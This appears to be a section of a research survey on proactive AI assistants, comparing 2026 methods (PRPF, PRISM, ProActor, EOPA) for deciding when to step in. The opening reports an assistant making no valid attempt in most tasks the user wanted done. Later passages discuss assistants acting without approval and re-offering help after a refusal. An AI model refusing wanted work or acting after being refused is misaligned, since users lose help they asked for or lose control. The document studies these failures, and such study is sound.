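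Claude Opus 5 chose the intervention depth the user wanted in only 52.4% of tasks, but the judges gave it an average trust rating of 4.25 out of 5. Across all runs, trust ratings correlated more strongly with the quality of the assistant's work (0.70) than with whether it chose the right depth (0.23).

The judges may not be as far from human opinion as these figures suggest. Many of the mismatches were on the cautious side. When the user wanted a task carried out, the assistant made no valid attempt in 77.21% of cases. The human participants also forgave caution more easily. The judges rated different material from the logs that the participants read, so the comparison is indirect.

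Proactivity-Gym also provides some evidence that doing good work and respecting limits are separate abilities. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning from none to the highest level increased its work-quality score from 50.0 to 58.9 out of 100, but the share of tasks in which it chose the right depth rose only from 51.2% to 53.9%. A developer who relied on the judges' ratings would see an assistant improve as its work got better, even if it still acted without approval as often as before.

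## Methods for deciding when to step in

Several methods from 2026 try to reduce missed triggers and unwarranted interventions by no longer relying on a single large language model to decide when to step in. They use a small model as a gate, estimate separately whether the user needs help and whether they would accept it, or learn the period during which an action is useful.

### A gate placed before the reasoning

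*ProactiveMobile*'s test cases require a model to decide both whether to help and how. *Perceive Before Reasoning*, from a team at Xiaomi and three universities, separates the two tasks because deciding whether to help requires caution, while deciding how requires breadth. Its system, PRPF, puts a gate with about 0.1 billion parameters in front of a main model with 9 billion.

The gate receives the usual *ProactiveMobile* inputs (profile, device, surroundings and recent actions), with the actions given as either text or a series of screenshots. One part of the gate combines the background information with a summary of all the actions, and another uses only the latest four. The gate then uses both parts to calculate a probability that the assistant should help.

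If the probability is below 0.78, PRPF stays silent and the main model never runs, so it can't correct the gate when the gate wrongly blocks a case. Otherwise, the gate picks the five most likely of 14 areas of phone use and passes on only the functions in those areas, which shortens the list from 63 functions to 20 or fewer on average. The main model then works out what the user is doing and either chooses functions or outputs "No recommendation".

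The figure of 0.78 reflects a decision to accept some missed triggers. The team required the gate to let through at least 90% of the cases that needed help, then chose the threshold that blocked as many of the other cases as possible.

### What the gate achieved

The test had 3,660 cases, about half with text and half with screenshots. All figures in the table are percentages. "Functions" is type accuracy, the share of cases in which the model chose exactly the right sequence of functions. "Success" also requires suitable details, such as the right search term. False triggers are a share of the cases in which the model should have stayed silent.

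| Model | Functions | Success | False triggers | False triggers, screenshots only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47.71 | 33.69 | 23.84 | 33.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.56 | 32.24 | 26.11 | 41.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.45 | 18.03 | 61.11 | 76.47 |
| ProactiveMobile 7B | 45.25 | 20.82 | 13.76 | 23.91 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained | 49.51 | 34.56 | 13.49 | 18.54 |
| PRPF | 55.00 | 41.15 | 7.21 | 17.99 |

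The commercial models had no special training for this benchmark, whereas PRPF was trained on 8,876 of its examples. The trained Qwen3.5-9B is a fairer comparison because it has the same base model and training examples as PRPF, but no gate. PRPF had about half as many false triggers as this model overall, but hardly fewer with screenshots. The gate blocked 1,235 of the 1,828 text cases but only 85 of the 1,832 screenshot cases, so an assistant that relies on reading the screen would gain little from the gate.

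PRPF's restraint depended more on the last stage of the main model's training than on the gate. In that stage, the model tried several answers to each case and received a reward for each one, with a large bonus for staying silent when silence was right. The false trigger rate rose from 7.21% to 15.56% when the team left out this stage, and to 9.74% when they removed only the gate's yes-or-no decision.

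Small differences between the false trigger rates mean little, because the rates don't all cover the same cases. PRPF's 7.21% matches 124 false triggers in 1,720 cases, although only 1,250 cases are labelled "no recommendation". This is probably because some cases have several accepted answers, including silence, and count towards the rate only if silence is the accepted answer closest to the model's own.

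### Where PRPF loses triggers

PRPF has a low false trigger rate, but it misses many triggers. The gate stayed shut in 239 of the 2,410 cases labelled as needing help. The error analysis counts 200 of these as mistakes, presumably because silence was also acceptable in the other 39. In another 689 of the labelled cases, the gate opened but the main model did nothing. In total, PRPF missed at least 889 triggers, or 37% of the 2,410 cases.

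Lowering the threshold could recover at most the 200 cases that the gate blocked by mistake. The other 689 misses depend on the main model, which may have learned to hold back too often from the bonus for correct silence. The published results don't include miss counts without the gate or without that training, so the number of misses each one added is unknown. PRPF's higher success rate does show that it didn't simply give up useful help to stay silent more often.

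PRPF recommended the wrong functions in 751 cases, and in 305 of them its answer shared no function with the reference answer. About half of those 305 involved travel, shopping or personal management. An assistant that makes this error detects that the user needs something but offers help with something else.

A gate can also make a passive model step in more often. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that links events on a computer to the files, apps and web pages they involve, then decides whether to call a language model and which of those items to show it. With this gate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught more than 97% of users' needs, up from 71%. Qwen3-8B offered help too readily, and only 15% of its offers were acceptable. The gate raised that share to 57%, while the model still caught 97% of needs, down from 99%.

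Better timing accounted for the smaller part of this gain. The gate's decisions raised the average F1 score across 14 models by 3.2 points compared with calling the language model at every event. Showing the models relevant items instead of random ones raised it by 8.6 points, which fits the finding in *HALO* that models gave better help when they had looked up records. The gate was also weak at recognising moments when any offer would be wrong. Given one such moment and one where an offer could be acceptable, it ranked the second higher 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

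### PRISM: need and acceptance as separate estimates

Users sometimes refuse help they need and accept help they don't. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, therefore have a model estimate both the probability that she needs help, n, and the probability that she would accept an offer, a. If C is the cost of an unwanted offer and M the cost of missing a chance to help, the assistant makes the offer when:

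a ≥ C ÷ (C + n × M)

This method lowers the acceptance threshold for unrequested help when the user is more likely to need it. Suppose a miss is twice as bad as an unwanted offer. If the user is 90% likely to need help, the assistant should make any offer she is at least 36% likely to accept. If she is only 20% likely to need it, the threshold rises to 71%. The assistant would therefore make an offer with a 60% chance of acceptance in the first case but not in the second.

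The model first makes both estimates quickly. If the estimate of acceptance is within 0.1 of the threshold, the model reasons once at greater length before deciding. About 11% of cases needed this slower step, which raised the 95th-percentile response time from 176 to 196 milliseconds. When the model always reasoned at length, that time was 312 milliseconds.

Fu and colleagues tested the system on 233 recorded clips from ProactiveBench, which cover coding, writing and daily life on a computer. Their false alarm rate is the share of offers that were unwanted, so it isn't comparable with PRPF's false trigger rate.

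| Model | Needs caught | Offers unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Proactive | 100% | 50.22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.12% | 27.64% |
| Qwen3-8B, before PRISM training | 73.79% | 26.67% |
| Qwen3-8B with PRISM | 98.88% | 22.94% |

Fu and colleagues emphasise PRISM's improvement over Qwen2-7B-Proactive, but the improvement is probably overstated. Qwen2-7B-Proactive's F1 score is identical to the best one that Lu and colleagues published for the same benchmark, so its figures may come from Lu and colleagues' trained judge, whereas three language models judged PRISM by majority vote. The judge and the instructions can make a large difference. Untrained Qwen3-8B made acceptable offers 73% of the time in Fu and colleagues' study and 15% of the time in the study of the graph-based gate.

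DeepSeek-R1, whose outputs PRISM learned from, is a better comparison. PRISM's rate of unwanted offers was about five percentage points lower, and the two models did not differ significantly in how many needs they caught. Human experts found a similar gap, rating 25.91% of PRISM's offers and 29.70% of DeepSeek-R1's as unwanted. Training the Qwen3-8B model to produce PRISM mainly reduced misses, from about 26% to 1%.

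Both estimates contributed to this result. When the system used only the estimate of acceptance, more than half of its offers were unwanted, which Fu and colleagues attribute to people accepting helpful offers that come at a bad time. When it used only the estimate of need, about 30% were unwanted. The estimates also have to be *calibrated*, meaning that events given a 70% probability should happen about 70% of the time. In a model without PRISM's training, adjusting the threshold to the estimated need gave a worse F1 score (70.29%) than a fixed threshold of 0.5 (80.74%).

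PRISM still has to trade unwanted offers against misses. When Fu and colleagues raised the penalty for an unwanted offer from 0.25 to 1.2 times the penalty for a miss, unwanted offers fell from 29.59% to 23.17%, but misses rose from none to about 10%.

The benefit of the slower step is less certain. The chosen margin of 0.1 reduced unwanted offers from 28.92% to 21.19%, but margins of 0.05 and 0.15 left them at about 25–26%. With only 233 clips, the advantage of 0.1 may be partly due to chance. According to an appendix, the code uses a formula in which the threshold rises with need, the reverse of the published rule, and all reported results come from this formula. But the observed response to higher costs fits the published rule better, so it is unclear which version produced the main figures.

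### ProActor: learning a window for action

PRPF and PRISM judge one moment at a time. A model trained to copy a single recorded moment may lose credit for acting slightly earlier, even if that would have been just as good. In *ProActor*, Ding, He and colleagues (2026) instead train a model on windows of time. The model follows conversations between customers and support staff or loan officers, and proposes software actions such as looking up an account.

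A language model finds the windows by reading the complete conversation and marking the turns at which each action would have been ready. The model in training then proposes several sets of actions at every turn. It is rewarded for matching the marked actions and for good timing, which another model judges. Training makes the proposals with higher rewards more likely.

On 692 customer-service conversations, one version of ProActor had the best timing score of the models compared, at 0.25. The best untrained model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.23, which is within the variation between ProActor's own results. Training raised ProActor's timing score by 44% but also nearly tripled the share of ready actions that fell outside the marked windows, to 10.9%, the highest rate in the comparison.

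The timing score favours early action because it credits any proposal made before the window closes. If the window runs from turn 10 to turn 14, a refund proposed at turn 2 scores as well as one proposed at turn 12. The labelling model also has access to later turns, so it may mark an action as ready before the conversation contains enough evidence for it. ProActor therefore mainly addresses late action and missed triggers, and as tested it increases unwarranted intervention.

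Asking untrained models to reason before answering usually had the opposite effect. With GPT-5.1, reasoning lowered the timing score from 0.20 to 0.16 and the rate of wrong triggers from 4.6% to 1.7%. Ding and colleagues describe this as hesitation, but for an assistant that can spend money, fewer wrong triggers might be worth a lower timing score.

### Learning from one user's reactions

All of these methods learn from many people's data or from labels, but the right moment to step in also varies from person to person. *Preference-Driven Online Adaptation for Personalized Interaction Initiation in Proactive AI Assistants* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EOPA, which counts how often a user wanted help or silence at a given time of day and during a given activity. When it has few observations, it relies mostly on the user's overall average.

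Suppose a user wants help at 10% of all moments, but wanted it on three of four mornings at breakfast. If the overall average counts as much as four observations, the estimate for breakfast is (3 + 0.4) ÷ (4 + 4), or about 43%. EOPA makes a similar estimate for the activity, combines the two by giving more weight to the one based on more observations, and adjusts its threshold as feedback arrives. In simulations, its F1 score for timing was 19.8 points higher than the best alternative's. F1 reflects both missed triggers and unwarranted interventions, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean fewer of each.

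The simulated users gave feedback after every decision, including decisions to stay silent. Real users rarely report that an assistant should have offered help but didn't, so an assistant deployed with them would learn much less about its misses. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) warns that real users may also ignore an assistant, give only partial feedback or change their preferences, and recommends giving them simple ways to correct what the assistant has learned.

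Limiting the number of questions is a blunter way to protect the user's attention. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) capped agents at one to three questions per task in simulated customer service. This reduced the estimated burden on the user by 36–73% and preserved 86–94% of the task score. But these users had requested the tasks, and an agent that ran out of questions carried on without asking. In a proactive assistant, the same design could replace needless questions with unapproved actions, unless the assistant must neither ask nor act after reaching the cap.

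### What the methods leave untouched

The table compares the methods by failure. It describes the effects in the published tests, which used different tasks and measures.

| Method | Missed triggers | Unwarranted interventions | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRPF | Gate blocks about 10% of needs; many more lost later | Fewer, mainly with text | No separate rule |
| Graph-based gate | Fewer with quiet models | Fewer | No separate rule |
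| PRISM | Far fewer than its untrained base model | Somewhat fewer | Can lower the estimate of acceptance |
| ProActor | Earlier proposals | More | No separate rule |
| EOPA | Better balance overall | Better balance overall | Adds to the count for silence |
| Question budget | Not tested | Fewer questions, with a risk of unapproved action | Doesn't bind later actions |

None of these methods makes a refusal binding. EOPA counts a refusal only as one more observation in favour of staying silent. If the user declines help at breakfast, the estimate falls from about 43% to (3 + 0.4) ÷ (5 + 4), or 38%.

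PRISM could repeat an offer that a user has just refused, even if the refusal lowers its estimate that she will accept. Suppose that estimate falls from 90% to 40%, and she is still 90% likely to need the help. Because 40% is above the 36% threshold in the earlier example, the assistant would make the offer again. Greater certainty about her need would make this more likely, as with the refused weather forecast.

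Better timing can indirectly reduce the number of ignored refusals. In the case where the assistant blocked Bob's number, Chen and colleagues note that it poorly understood the routines of its user, a developer. A good method for deciding when to step in might have kept the assistant from asking him about the message, so he would have had nothing to refuse. A method that halves the number of needless questions may halve the number of ignored refusals without making the assistant any more likely to obey a refusal.

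Some of the papers recommend safeguards that they don't test. *Perceive Before Reasoning* calls for letting users switch off proactive help for individual apps, and Ding and colleagues want explicit consent before irreversible actions. A phone assistant would need these safeguards as well as a gate, along with limits in code on refused actions. A check only at the gate would come too early to stop an assistant that asks, is refused and then acts anyway.

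### Tests with real users

The published experiments with PRPF, PRISM and ProActor used recorded or constructed cases. Seven volunteers helped validate PRISM's judges, but none of the experiments had people use the assistant in their daily lives and accept, ignore or refuse its help. The results therefore can't show whether users would keep the assistant on after a month.

Some related systems have been tested more with people. In *ProAgent* (2025), 20 participants rated help based on sensor data from their own lives. They preferred concrete information, such as arrival times, to general questions about whether they needed help, which they often found intrusive. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) describes a two-week study of ComPeer, a conversational agent for emotional support, with 18 users. They accepted identical suggestions three times as often at moments they considered appropriate.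 This supports the attention to timing, although people may also be more likely to call a moment appropriate when they liked the suggestion.

*Help Without Being Asked* (Liu, He and Zhang, 2026) describes the longest deployment, a customer-support system called Vigil that ran for more than ten months on ByteDance's cloud platform. Vigil follows chats between customers and support staff, and answers a customer's question unprompted if it falls within Vigil's field. It can decline to answer when it has too little evidence, and its software blocks any answer that is too similar to one it has already sent in the same chat. A phone assistant could use a similar check to avoid repeating offers. But Vigil's customers have already stated their needs, so its long use is weak evidence that a phone assistant can infer unstated needs.

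Tang and colleagues argue that a better score for detecting triggers doesn't show that users benefit, and that researchers should estimate how much more an intervention helps than staying silent. With users' consent, a manufacturer could estimate this by randomly withholding some low-risk offers the assistant was about to make. If people renewed their passports or kept their appointments just as often without the offers, the offers were unnecessary, even if users had accepted many of them.
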